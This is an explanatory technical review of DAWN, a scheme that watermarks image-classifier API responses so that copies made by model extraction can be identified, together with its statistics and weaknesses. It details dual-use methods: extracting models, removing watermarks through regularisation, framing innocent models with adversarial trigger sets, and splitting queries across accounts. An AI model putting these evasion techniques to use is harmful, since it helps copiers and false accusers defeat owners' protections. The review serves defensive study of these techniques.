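# Whether watermarks in a model's API responses survive regularisation, added noise and attempts to find the trigger set

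## Copying a model through its API, and watermarks meant to reveal it

An API watermark is a mark of ownership that a company hides in the answers its machine-learning model gives to customers. The customer's software sends inputs over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answers, while the model itself stays on the company's servers. The company deliberately returns wrong answers to a small, secret fraction of inputs, which does very little harm to honest customers. If a customer trains a rival model on the answers, that model learns the wrong ones too, and the company can later send it the same inputs and look for the same mistakes.

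Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) introduced the first scheme of this kind, for neural networks that classify images, in *DAWN* (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks). DAWN alters fewer than 0.5% of responses, and they measured a 0.03 to 0.5% loss in the service's accuracy. They reported that, against the two leading copying methods of the time, an owner could prove a copy's origin with confidence above 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, meaning a chance of error below one in 18 quintillion. They also reported that the watermark resists a copier's attempts to remove it, but this is much harder to establish because the copier controls how the copy is trained.

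### Model extraction

Suppose a company has trained a classifier to identify which of 200 bird species appears in a photograph. Experts labelled the training photographs by hand, at great expense. A competitor has 50,000 unlabelled bird photographs from the web. It sends each one to the company's API and records the species returned, which gives it a labelled training set for the price of 50,000 queries. It then trains its own network on this set. The competitor has seen neither the company's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) nor its training data, yet its network identifies birds almost as well as the company's.

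This is called model extraction. The company's classifier is the victim model, and the competitor's copy is the surrogate. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacker's aim as duplicating what a model does without prior knowledge of its structure or parameters. The survey groups model extraction with three attacks that target the training data instead, for example by working out whether it included a particular person's record.

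A classifier of this sort computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Some APIs return all the probabilities and others return only the predicted class, and a copier can train on either. The copier succeeds if the surrogate's test accuracy, the share of ordinary, unseen inputs it classifies correctly, comes close to the victim's. Copiers also want to use as few queries as possible.

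In the extraction attacks Szyller and colleagues describe, a copier may guess the victim's architecture from the task or start from a large public network already trained on general images. The usual obstacle is data, because a copier rarely has inputs from the same distribution as the victim's training set and has to use related photographs, generic ones or synthetic images. Some copiers send all their queries before training the surrogate, while others alternate between the two, using the half-trained surrogate to design the next batch of inputs. Earlier experiments had found that a good copy needs at least as much capacity (roughly, the number of adjustable parameters) as the victim. This helps the owner, because a network with spare capacity can also store a watermark.

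Copying a model through its API is difficult to prevent, since the queries used can be much like any customer's. Watermarks are meant to make the copy recognisable if copying succeeds.

### Watermarks that the owner trains in

The older way to mark a classifier uses a trigger set, a secret list of inputs with deliberately wrong labels. The bird company might take 100 abstract drawings, assign each a species at random, and mix them into the training data. The finished network classifies birds as before and also gives the drawings their assigned labels. If the company later suspects that another firm is running its network, it sends the drawings to that firm's API. An unrelated bird classifier would match the secret labels only occasionally, so a network that matches most of them almost certainly came from the company. The company can run this test without access to the suspect network's parameters.

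Trigger-set watermarking works because large neural networks have far more parameters than their main task requires and can fit labels that follow no rule. Attackers exploit the same property when they plant a backdoor, a hidden response to chosen inputs. A trigger-set watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants in its own model.

The watermark works well against someone who steals the file containing the network, because the stolen parameters include whatever produces the secret answers. But a surrogate made by extraction learns only from the competitor's queries and the API's answers. In the example, the competitor sends photographs of birds and receives normal answers, so none of the 50,000 pairs contains any information about abstract drawings. When the company sends the drawings to the surrogate, the surrogate gives whatever answers a bird classifier happens to give, and the test fails.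 An owner might transfer part of the watermark by choosing triggers that resemble ordinary inputs, but the basic design doesn't ensure this.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues shows that the field closely tied watermarking to the owner's training of the model. It places watermarks among the defences a company applies while training a model. For the later phase, when the model is answering queries, it lists only cryptography and adversarial machine learning.

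### Moving the mark into the answers

An API watermark belongs to that later phase. The victim model stays unchanged, and a component in front of it changes some of its answers before the client receives them. In the bird example, a rate of 0.4% gives about 200 changed answers among the 50,000. A photograph of a heron, for example, is labelled "kingfisher". In DAWN, a secret key and the input together determine which answers change. The 200 photographs and their false labels become the trigger set for this client. The competitor assumes the API's answers are correct and trains its surrogate on all 50,000 pairs, unknowingly embedding the watermark in it. Because each client sends different inputs, the watermark can also show whose queries were used to train the surrogate.

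This solves the problem of transfer, but Szyller and colleagues point out drawbacks for the owner. The first is that the owner has no control over training. A company that marks its own network can repeat the trigger examples until the network gives the intended answer to every one, and can check the result before release. With an API watermark, the copier chooses the architecture and how long to train, and can discard any examples or add noise at any stage.

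The owner can also only relabel the inputs the client sends, whereas someone planting an ordinary backdoor can often add examples of their own making to the training data. The restriction matters because a network can attach a false label to an abstract drawing, which lies far from every bird photograph, without affecting its other answers. The mislabelled heron lies among hundreds of correctly labelled herons, and everything the surrogate learns from those pulls its answer on the marked photograph back towards "heron".

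The owner can't make up for these handicaps by returning more wrong answers. DAWN does not try to tell copiers from honest customers, so every client receives wrong answers at the same rate, and a rate high enough for a copy to learn them reliably would ruin the service. However, the owner no longer has to care whether the marked model performs well, because that model belongs to someone else.

All of this assumes that the owner can eventually query the copy. DAWN covers copiers who offer the copy to the public through their own API, but not those who keep it for private use. Szyller and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that a public rival hurts the owner's business most.

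### Memorisation, overfitting and regularisation

Whether a surrogate keeps the watermark depends on how it learns individual examples. Training goes through the examples repeatedly and adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to bring its answers closer to the given labels. The network may learn a general pattern, such as the long bill and grey back that most herons share, which also helps with photographs it has never processed. Or it may memorise a photograph by fitting a detail peculiar to it, such as the exact arrangement of reeds behind the bird, which helps with that photograph alone.

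Overfitting is memorisation that comes at the expense of general patterns. Its usual symptom is that accuracy on the training examples keeps rising while test accuracy stalls or falls. Engineers counter it with regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages a network from memorising individual examples. One common form penalises large parameter values. Another switches off random parts of the network at each step, so that it can't rely on any single part. Stopping training early also works, because networks tend to learn broad patterns first and odd cases later. So does cropping, flipping or recolouring the training photographs on each pass, which leaves fewer fixed details to memorise.

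The marked responses in a scheme like DAWN are the kind of examples that regularisation suppresses. A secret key selects them, so nothing visible in the photographs explains why one heron is labelled a kingfisher and the next is not. The surrogate can reproduce the false label only by memorising it. A copier can therefore use regularisation, which many engineers would use anyway to improve test accuracy, to discourage the memorisation that the watermark depends on.

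The owner has two reasons to hope the watermark survives regularisation. Large networks can fit many arbitrary labels, so moderate regularisation may leave a few hundred false ones in place. Regularisation also affects rare examples with correct labels, such as the only photograph of a young heron in unusual plumage, which a network may have to memorise too. If the copier regularises hard enough to remove the false labels, the model may also forget some of the rare correct ones, which would lower its test accuracy. The size of the drop has to be measured by experiment, since it depends on the data, the network and the share of marked responses, and a result for a small image set may not hold for a large one.

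### What counts as removal

Watermark accuracy is the share of the trigger set on which the suspected copy gives the altered answer, and test accuracy measures how useful the copy still is. A copier removes the watermark by bringing watermark accuracy below the level required for the ownership test while keeping the copy useful. Szyller and colleagues call the owner's corresponding requirement unremovability, meaning that a copier cannot get rid of the watermark without losing so much accuracy that the copy becomes unusable.

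The illustrative figures below show why neither number is enough alone. They assume an ownership test that tolerates a 30% error rate, so a model counts as a copy if its watermark accuracy is at least 70%.

| How the copier trained the surrogate | Watermark accuracy | Test accuracy | Removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 85% | No |
| Light regularisation | 80% | 85% | No: the test still succeeds |
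| Stronger regularisation | 40% | 84% | Yes |
| Extreme regularisation | 5% | 50% | No: the copy has lost its value |

In the second row, the watermark is weaker but still identifies the copy. In the third, the surrogate reproduces 40% of the altered answers, far more than chance would explain, but the test doesn't flag it because the threshold is 70%. A lower threshold would catch this copy but would also be more likely to flag a model that wasn't copied. Whether a watermark "survives" therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the training.

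"Useful" is the less precise half of the definition. Formally, *DAWN* counts a watermark as unremovable only if the cleaned copy is much less accurate than the victim model. But a copy is often somewhat less accurate than its victim to begin with, so this comparison combines the accuracy lost in copying with the accuracy lost in removing the watermark. Comparing the copy with and without the removal attempt isolates the second loss. A copier would probably compare the cleaned copy with the best model they could have trained without the API. A copy that loses five points of accuracy when its watermark is removed may still be better than that model.

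### Distillation of commercial language models in 2026

The dispute over copying has since moved from image classifiers to language models, where training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is usually called distillation. Developers legitimately distil their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese firms. China's embassy had dismissed an earlier White House memo on the subject as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. By October, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening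 our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The defences in the February post do not include watermarks. Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through network addresses and account data, which are evidence about the queries rather than the finished copies. Watermarks are also absent from the October measures as 许 described them in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn: limits on access to the model's written reasoning, filters that block attempts to extract it, and higher costs for repeated attempts. The US agencies do advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, as an API watermark does, but to make the answers less valuable for training, not to prove ownership later. Anthropic did announce a watermark in August, in *How Claude’s text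 watermark works* (2026), with the stated purpose of estimating whether Claude helped to write a given text, as the EU AI Act requires. The announcement does not present it as a way to recognise a model trained on that text, and the mark carries nothing that identifies a customer.

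## How API responses are marked and a suspected copy is tested

For each query, DAWN uses the query and a secret key to determine whether to alter the answer and which wrong answer to return, so a copier can't predict either choice and a repeated query gets the same answer. The model's owner keeps a dated record of the altered answers each client received, and a judge later compares that record with the answers of a suspected copy.

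### Marking a response

DAWN first puts the query photograph and the secret key through a keyed hash, a function that combines them into 256 random-looking bits. The same photograph and key always give the same bits, but nobody without the key can work them out, and changing one pixel gives unrelated bits.

The first 128 bits of the hash determine whether the software marks the response. It reads them as a whole number between 0 and 2¹²⁸ and marks the response if that number is below the marking rate multiplied by 2¹²⁸. Hash values are spread evenly over this range, so at a rate of 0.4% the software marks the responses to about four in every thousand queries, whoever sends them.

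The other 128 bits determine the wrong answer. Suppose the victim model gives a photograph a probability of 90% for heron, 6% for egret and 3% for kingfisher. DAWN shuffles the highest probabilities among their classes, using the 128 bits as the key, so the client might receive 90% for kingfisher and 6% for heron. If the API returns only the predicted class, the client receives "kingfisher". The key is long enough to shuffle up to 34 classes securely, because 34 items have slightly fewer than 2¹²⁸ possible orders.

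This method works with any classifier. A marked response contains the same probabilities as a genuine one, in a different order. A copier who learned that an answer was false still couldn't undo the shuffle. Some shuffles leave the highest probability in place. The owner has to keep these out of the trigger set because the judge will check that every altered answer differs from the victim model's own.

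If DAWN hashed the photograph itself, a copier could send the same photograph twice, the second time with a few pixels changed. If DAWN had marked the first response, it would almost certainly not mark the second, and the copier could discard both because they disagreed. Szyller and colleagues therefore hash a coarse summary of the photograph. They run the photograph halfway through the victim model, read 100 numbers from a middle layer, and replace each with a one or a zero depending on whether it is above its median over 5,000 training images. Near-identical photographs usually have the same summary and therefore the same hash, so DAWN marks both or neither. Szyller and colleagues left this step out of the experiments in which they trained copies. A real deployment would mark similar queries in groups, which could change how easily a copy learns the false labels.

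Honest customers also receive some of the deliberate errors. A customer who doubts a marked response and asks again gets the same error, because the answer to a query never changes. In *DynaMarks*, Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022) object that such errors can be unacceptable in applications such as cancer diagnosis and malware detection. They add that DAWN needs queries to pass through a trusted server, so it can't protect a model that runs on a customer's own device. These drawbacks limit where an owner can use DAWN, but they don't affect whether a copy keeps the watermark.

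### Registering the marks and testing a copy

The owner has to fix each client's trigger set before any dispute begins. Otherwise the owner could query the accused model first, collect some of its mistakes and claim to have planted them. DAWN requires the owner to publish a hash of each set on a time-stamped public board, such as a blockchain. The hash keeps the set secret, but any later change would produce a different hash. The owner first publishes a hash of the victim model, then one for each client's trigger set, and can add updated hashes as a client sends more queries.

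When the owner suspects a copy, it gives the judge the victim model and the trigger set in confidence, along with the address of the suspect's API. The judge could be a program running in secure hardware. It declares the suspect a copy only if all of these hold:

1. The hash of the trigger set is on the public board.
2. The hash of the victim model matches the one registered with that trigger set.
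3. The owner published the model's hash before the trigger set's.
4. The suspected copy gives the altered answer to enough of the trigger queries.
5. The victim model's own answer differs from the altered one on every trigger query.

The accused company can contest the verdict by handing over its model. The judge compares the model's answers to the trigger queries with the API's to confirm that they are the same model, then looks for the model's hash on the board. If the accused published its hash before the owner did, the judge declares its model an original. A company cannot use this defence if it never registered its model, or if it built its model independently but later than the owner. Such companies rely on the fourth check, which an unrelated model should be very unlikely to pass.

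### The chance of a false match

The fourth check counts the trigger queries to which the suspect does not give the altered answer. The suspect passes as a copy if their share stays within the tolerated error rate, e. Szyller and colleagues assume that an unrelated model picks each of the m classes with equal probability, which makes the chance match rate 1/m. With n trigger queries, the probability of a false match is then

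P = Σ C(n, i) · ((m − 1)/m)^i · (1/m)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to ⌊e·n⌋

Here i is the number of mismatches, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n queries mismatch, and ⌊e·n⌋ is e times n rounded down, the most mismatches the test allows. The calculation is the same as for the chance of getting at least a given number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in m.

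The probability falls exponentially as the owner adds marks, and it falls faster when there are more classes. With 256 classes, 70 marks bring it below 2⁻⁶⁴ even at a tolerated error rate of e = 0.8. For m classes, the tolerated error rate must stay below (m − 1)/m, the share of marks that an unrelated model would miss on average, which is 90% for ten classes. (The paper prints this limit as (1 − m)/m, a negative number.) The rate must also exceed the share of marks that a real copy fails to reproduce.

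### A service with one million clients

Szyller and colleagues give an example in which the victim model recognises handwritten digits, so there are ten classes, and the service has one million clients. They set e at 0.5 and want a chance of error below 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. If the owner does not know which client made the copy, the judge has to test the suspect against all one million trigger sets. Each test could produce a match by coincidence, so the chance of error per test has to be a million times smaller, 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶.

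The calculation gives 109 marks. The test allows up to 54 mismatches, so a suspected copy must match at least 55 marks. An unrelated model that matched 10% of the time would match about 11 on average, and its chance of reaching 55 is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶, which meets the requirement.

According to earlier extraction experiments, a copier needs about 25,600 queries to copy this model. To place 109 marks among them, the owner has to alter 0.426% of the responses (109/25,600), or about one in 235. The victim model's test accuracy drops from 99.1% to 98.7%. The paper's formula for the rate mistakenly divides queries by marks, which would give 235 instead of 0.00426, but its table of results uses the correct ratio.

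Tasks with more classes need fewer marks. A model with 43 classes needs 47, and one with 256 classes needs 27. Across the paper's six models, the required rate ranges from 0.027% to 0.426%.

The number of marks varies because the hash treats each query separately. A copier who sends 25,600 queries might receive 90 marks instead of the average 109. The chance of a false match would then be about 10⁻²¹ per test and 10⁻¹⁵ across a million tests, which misses the target but is still negligible.

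The number of test queries is a more practical difficulty. Checking a million trigger sets of 109 queries each takes 109 million queries to the suspect's API, over 4,000 times as many as the copier needed to extract the model. Szyller and colleagues suggest a quick first pass, which takes five queries per trigger set for a 256-class model. They also assume that the judge pays nothing for queries, but a real API would probably charge for them or limit them, so the owner has good reason to narrow down the suspects first.

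### Results against two extraction attacks

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two extraction attacks, PRADA and KnockOff. PRADA suits a copier with little data. It trains a surrogate on the API's answers to a few real images (ten per class for digits and traffic signs), uses that surrogate to design synthetic images, and repeats the process. KnockOff sends the API 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, regardless of what the victim model classifies, and uses the returned probabilities to adjust a large network already trained on general images. At e = 0.5, the owner can identify any copy whose watermark accuracy is above 50%.

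| Attack and task | Victim's test accuracy | Copy's test accuracy without DAWN | Copy's test accuracy with DAWN | Watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, handwritten digits | 98.71% | 95% | 78.93% | 100% |
| PRADA, traffic signs | 91.50% | 61.00% | 61.43% | 98.23% |
| PRADA, ten kinds of object | 84.53% | 60.03% | 60.95% | 71.17% |
| KnockOff, traffic signs | 98.42% | 97.43% | 97.72% | 100% |
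| KnockOff, ten kinds of object | 94.66% | 88.27% | 88.41% | 100% |
| KnockOff, 256 kinds of object | 74.62% | 72.74% | 71.98% | 93.54% |

All six copies pass the test. Except for the digit model, the false labels barely change the copy's test accuracy, so a drop in quality wouldn't alert a copier to them. The three KnockOff copies matter most because their accuracy is within about six percentage points of their victims'. Two of the PRADA copies are more than 20 points less accurate than their victims, so a rival would have little use for them.

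The paper gives inconsistent watermark accuracies for the KnockOff copy for traffic signs (GTSRB-RN34). The main results report 100%, but the appendix reports 72.54% before any pruning (setting some of the copy's parameters to zero) or noise in the test queries. The figures may come from separate runs, since 72.54% corresponds to 37 matches out of 51 and can't arise from the 47 marks in the deployment calculation. Either figure is enough to identify the copy at e = 0.5.

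The digit copy raises a similar doubt. In the test with noisy queries, its watermark accuracy includes values such as 92.30% and 53.84%, which are multiples of one thirteenth and impossible with 109 marks. If the trigger set had only 13 members, the probability of a perfect score by chance would be one in ten trillion. That is strong evidence, but the 109 marks were meant to reduce the probability much further, to 2⁻⁶⁴.

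### How much of the watermark must survive

None of these six copiers tried to remove the watermark. When Szyller and colleagues trained other copies with strong regularisation, several kept only about 20 to 35% of the marks. They argue that the owner can raise the tolerated error rate to 0.8, so that a copy needs to match only 20% of the trigger set. They say the test remains reliable because those experiments used 250 marks. Under their formula, it does for models with 43 or 256 classes, but not for models with ten.

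With ten classes, an unrelated model would match 25 of the 250 marks on average, and would have a 1.7 in a million chance of matching at least 50. A score of 50 would therefore be good evidence against one client the owner had named in advance. Across a million trigger sets, however, every unrelated model would reach 50 on 1.7 sets on average, and would have about an 80% chance of doing so on at least one. The test therefore could not show which client made the copy, or whether any client did.

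The test is weaker still with the 109 marks in the deployment example. A copy that kept a quarter of them would match 27, and an unrelated model would match at least 27 with a probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶.

An owner who follows the formula therefore can't make a weak watermark on a ten-class model pass by loosening the test. The owner also can't choose a value of e that gives a match after seeing the result, because that would make a coincidental match more likely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, argue that a judge must fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any.

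### Measuring the chance match rate

These calculations assume that an unrelated model guesses at random. But the models an owner would accuse are accurate, and the altered answer is usually wrong. When it is wrong, an accurate unrelated model can match it only by making the same mistake that the secret key selected.

Suppose an unrelated ten-class model is right 90% of the time. It errs on 10% of the trigger queries, and if its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it gives the altered answer to about 1.1% of the queries. In general, an unrelated model with m classes and test accuracy a gives the altered answer by chance at a rate of roughly (1 − a)/(m − 1). With ten classes, the rate is 4.4% at 60% accuracy and reaches 10% only if the model is no better than guessing.

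This estimate is also imperfect, because two effects raise the chance match rate by amounts that depend on the task. First, the victim model sometimes errs, and the shuffle may then happen to produce the correct answer, which an accurate unrelated model will match. Second, DAWN shuffles the classes with the highest probabilities, so the altered answer for a heron may be "egret", the mistake another bird classifier is most likely to make.

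Liu and colleagues measured the rate directly by training several independent models and testing them on DAWN trigger sets of 100 images. The highest match rate was 1.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 3.0% on ten ImageNet classes. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with only two possible labels, it was 7.0%, compared with the 50% expected under the uniform assumption.

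The difference has a large effect on the evidence. The table below applies the binomial formula with different chance match rates.

| Matches required | Chance match rate | Chance of a false match per test | Expected false matches in a million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 109 | 10% | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50 of 250 | 10% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 |
| 50 of 250 | 1% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴² |
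| 27 of 109 | 10% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 |
| 27 of 109 | 3% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 27 of 109 | 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |

If unrelated models match 1% of the watermark, a copy that keeps a quarter of it is easier to identify than a copy that keeps half when unrelated models match 10%. Szyller and colleagues were therefore probably right that a watermark accuracy of 20 to 35% can still prove copying, but their formula doesn't support the claim for ten classes, so the owner needs to measure how often unrelated models match.

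The smallest probabilities in the table should be treated with some caution. A probability of 10⁻²⁹ is too small to check by experiment, so the figure depends on the binomial formula holding at that extreme. It also assumes that the accused model resembles the independent models used to estimate the match rate. A less accurate model, or one trained on data with similar labelling errors, might match more often. Using the highest rate among many varied models would be safer than using the average.

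In *SoK*, a study of how well watermarks resist removal, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) also derived thresholds from unmarked models. They tested 30 models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, each on 100 random trigger sets of 100 images, and set each threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time. For DAWN, the thresholds were 16.41% on CIFAR-10 and 0.61% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

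The two experiments chose their false labels differently, which may explain why the CIFAR-10 threshold seems too high for a chance match rate of 1%. Lukas and colleagues assigned theirs at random. If the draw includes all ten classes, a random label matches a model's answer one time in ten, however accurate the model is. A 10% match rate would put the threshold for a 5% error rate at about 15% for 100 marks, and a match rate of one in 1,000 would put it at about 0.6%. Both are close to what they found. A 5% error rate is far too high for accusations against real companies, because it would produce about 50,000 false matches in a million tests.

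Lukas and colleagues recommend that designers of watermarks state how to derive the threshold, and note that measuring it takes a lot of computation because it requires training many unmarked models. For ImageNet they avoided most of this training by using publicly available networks, but an owner with an unusual task might not find any.

The judge also has to consider how strongly real copies match. Liu and colleagues compare three thresholds for DAWN on CIFAR-10. The lowest, 1.0%, is the best match rate among independent models, and the highest, 76.0%, is the worst among known copies. Liu and colleagues prefer a middle value, 38.5%, which averages over both groups. They made their copies by adjusting the victim model itself, which keeps a copy closer to the victim than most extraction attacks would. A judge who required 76% would have cleared the PRADA copy, which had a watermark accuracy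 of 71.17%, while the middle threshold would have caught it. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

### False accusations

So far we have assumed that the owner is honest and that an unrelated model could match the trigger set only by accident. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who builds a trigger set that unrelated models will match. Their attack uses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person still recognises the same thing, but a classifier gives a particular wrong answer. These changes often transfer, meaning that an image designed to fool one classifier also fools others trained for the same task.

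Against DAWN, the accuser starts with ordinary images and uses the secret key to compute the false label for each. The accuser then adjusts each image until their own model, and several others trained for the purpose, give that label. More than 88% of the adjusted images keep the same summary under DAWN's mapping, so their labels under the key stay the same, and the accuser can drop the rest. The accuser then registers the remaining images as queries from a client.

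On CIFAR-10, an innocent model with a different architecture and different training data matched 69.3% of such a trigger set. The figure rose to 78.3% when the two models shared training data and to 100% when they shared an architecture. On the ten ImageNet classes, it ranged from 87.6% to 97.0%. Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service whose architecture and training data they did not know. It matched 68.0% of a set of altered face photographs. Preparing a trigger set took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, excluding the time to train the helper models.

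All these results exceed the 50% required in DAWN's deployment example. A stricter threshold offers only partial protection. Liu and colleagues write that the attack also succeeds against DAWN at their highest threshold, but on CIFAR-10 the 69.3% match is below the 76% required.

The time-stamped commitments don't stop this attack, because the crafted images work against models that don't exist yet. The accuser can register the images and wait for a competitor's model. The judge's fifth check should be harder to pass, since the accuser's own model must disagree with the false labels, and the accuser designed the images to make it agree. Liu and colleagues get around this by having the accuser retrain the model to label the crafted images correctly before registering it.

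The judge can't tell whether a client ever sent the images. Having clients sign their queries would help only if the signature belonged to the accused company, because an accuser could otherwise open a client account on its own API and send the crafted images itself. Letting the judge choose the trigger set works for some other watermarks, but not for DAWN, whose triggers have to come from a client's queries.

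The most promising safeguard Liu and colleagues discuss is for the judge to train several independent models, run the trigger set on them, and reject the claim if they match too. This also measures how often models match by chance, so it protects innocent companies from both coincidence and fraud. An accuser who can submit many claims could still learn how the judge's models behave and design images that fool other models but not the judge's, so the judge has to limit claims or charge for them.

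*FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also succeeded against three fingerprinting methods, which plant no watermark and try to recognise a copy from the victim model's natural behaviour.

### Splitting queries among accounts

A copier can also spread the queries over several accounts. DAWN alters the same responses whichever account sends the query, so a surrogate trained on the combined answers still learns the combined trigger set. But the owner registers a separate, smaller trigger set for each account.

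If ten accounts share the 25,600 queries of the digit example, each receives about 11 marks. At e = 0.5, a match needs six of them. Under the uniform assumption, an unrelated model would reach six with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A million trigger sets would therefore produce roughly 300 false matches, and the test could not distinguish these from the matches for the ten guilty accounts.

Szyller and colleagues answer that the owner can raise the marking rate in proportion to the number of colluding accounts. Protecting their 256-class model against 35 accounts would require a rate of 0.945%, which they consider acceptable. This fails for the digit model, because the owner would have to alter about 15% of all responses to protect it against the same number of accounts.

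Measuring how often unrelated models match by chance also helps here. If they match 1% of the time, the chance of six matches out of 11 drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a million tests would produce an expected 0.0004 false matches. The owner could then identify all ten accounts without altering more responses. But with 100 accounts, each would have only about one mark, and no threshold could separate them from innocent clients. The owner would have to find out which accounts belong together and pool their trigger sets.

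Szyller and colleagues expect at most a few tens of colluding accounts. They suggest making registration harder, for example by requiring a verified phone number or credit card, and linking accounts through network addresses and query patterns. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 used thousands of accounts, far more than they expected.

DAWN can also implicate the wrong client because it marks a given query the same way for every account. Szyller and colleagues rely on different clients sending different queries, but clients may use the same public photographs. If a copier sends 100,000 ImageNet photographs and an honest client has sent a few thousand of the same ones, the copy will match the honest client's trigger set too. The judge would correctly identify the model as a copy but wrongly name the honest client as one of its makers.

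## Training the copy with regularisation

Someone copying a model can use regularisation to attack the watermark without knowing which answers the API altered. Szyller and colleagues tested this on copies that classify digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. Regularisation removed the watermark from one of their networks with little loss of accuracy. On the others, it left the watermark in place or seriously reduced accuracy, but some of those runs failed for reasons probably unrelated to the watermark.

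### Shared patterns come before isolated errors

When a network trains with cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, each photograph pushes it towards that photograph's label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. Suppose a surrogate network that classifies ten bird species trains on 300 photographs of herons, of which the API has labelled 299 "heron" and one "kingfisher". At the start the network gives every species a probability of 10%, so each photograph pushes with a strength of 0.9. Pushes from similar photographs add up to about 269 towards "heron" and 0.9 towards "kingfisher", so the network learns to label all 300 photographs "heron".

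Later in training, once the network gives "heron" a probability of 99.9%, the 299 correctly labelled photographs push with a combined strength of only 0.3. The marked photograph now pushes with a strength of nearly 1, because the network gives its label almost no probability, so the network starts to fit whatever distinguishes that photograph from the rest.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) derives this reversal for a linear classifier, which first learns from the correct labels and, if the inputs have enough dimensions, eventually memorises every false one. The paper extends the analysis to neural networks. To prevent memorisation, training has to keep the gradient from correctly labelled examples large and cancel the gradient from mislabelled ones.

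Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) observed the same order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images, and the networks reached their best accuracy on new images before they had fitted the training labels. They also trained networks on either the real CIFAR-10 labels or entirely random ones, using several kinds of regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, was the most effective. It could reduce the share of random labels a network fitted while losing little accuracy on the real task.

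*Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recounts a 2017 finding that networks fit random labels completely and that no standard regularisation method helped to prevent this. This earlier result is compatible with the finding by Arpit and colleagues, who mainly claim that regularisation slows memorisation. A copier who regularises but trains for long enough may still end up with the watermark.

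DAWN's false labels are also much rarer, at about one in 200. In the unregularised DAWN runs, watermark accuracy rose with test accuracy, without a visible delay, and was usually slightly higher. Szyller and colleagues measured both every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so they could have missed a short delay early in training.

### What each method does to a false label

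Weight decay penalises large parameters. The network minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where L is the average loss over the training examples, w stands for all the parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With step size η, each training step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks every parameter a little at each training step unless the data counteract it. In a simple weighted sum, if a parameter affects the answer to only one of N photographs, that photograph contributes 1/N of the average loss and can sustain a parameter size of at most s/(Nλ), where s measures how strongly the photograph responds to the parameter. A parameter that helps with k photographs can grow up to k times as large. With N = 50,000 and λ = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the limit is s/15 for a single marked photograph and about 333s for a pattern shared by 5,000 photographs. The limit applies to each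 parameter separately, so a network with thousands of parameters that respond to the marked photograph can still memorise its label through many small changes.

Dropout switches off each unit of the network with probability p at every training step and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. If the memory of a marked photograph depends on five particular units, a dropout rate of 0.5 leaves all five active in only one step out of 32 on average. Patterns that many herons share usually involve many interchangeable units, so dropout disrupts them less. A false label could also survive if the network stored it in several places, but this takes spare units.

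The copier could also choose a smaller network, hoping it has enough capacity to learn the task but not the false labels, but memorising the false labels takes very little capacity. Listing which 250 of 60,000 digits are marked, and the false label for each, takes about 3,100 bits. The smallest network in the DAWN experiments has 62,346 parameters, or about 20 per bit. Arpit and colleagues found that smaller networks and larger datasets both slow memorisation, so the copier could send more queries instead of shrinking the network, but the API would then alter proportionally more answers.

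In early stopping, the copier holds some images out of training and keeps the version of the network that is most accurate on them. The copier usually ends training after a fixed number of epochs without improvement. Early stopping removes the watermark only if the most accurate version comes from an epoch before the network has memorised the false labels.

Label smoothing changes the target probabilities from 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others to 1 − α + α/m and α/m, where m is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Training no longer drives the probabilities past these values, so the network becomes less certain of every label. But the false class still has the highest target, and the ownership test depends only on which class has the highest probability. There is therefore little reason to expect smoothing to remove the watermark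 by itself, though Szyller and colleagues did not test it.

### The DAWN experiment

Szyller and colleagues gave the copier better conditions than a real extraction attack offers. The copier had the whole training set for each task, with every label correct except for 250 marks. These made up 0.4% of the digits and about 1% of the smallest dataset, which has 256 kinds of object. For each network, the researchers chose the weight-decay strength that maximised the gap between test accuracy and watermark accuracy, which a real copier couldn't do without the trigger set. They used a large number of marks to make the owner's task harder, since the copy had to learn more isolated errors.

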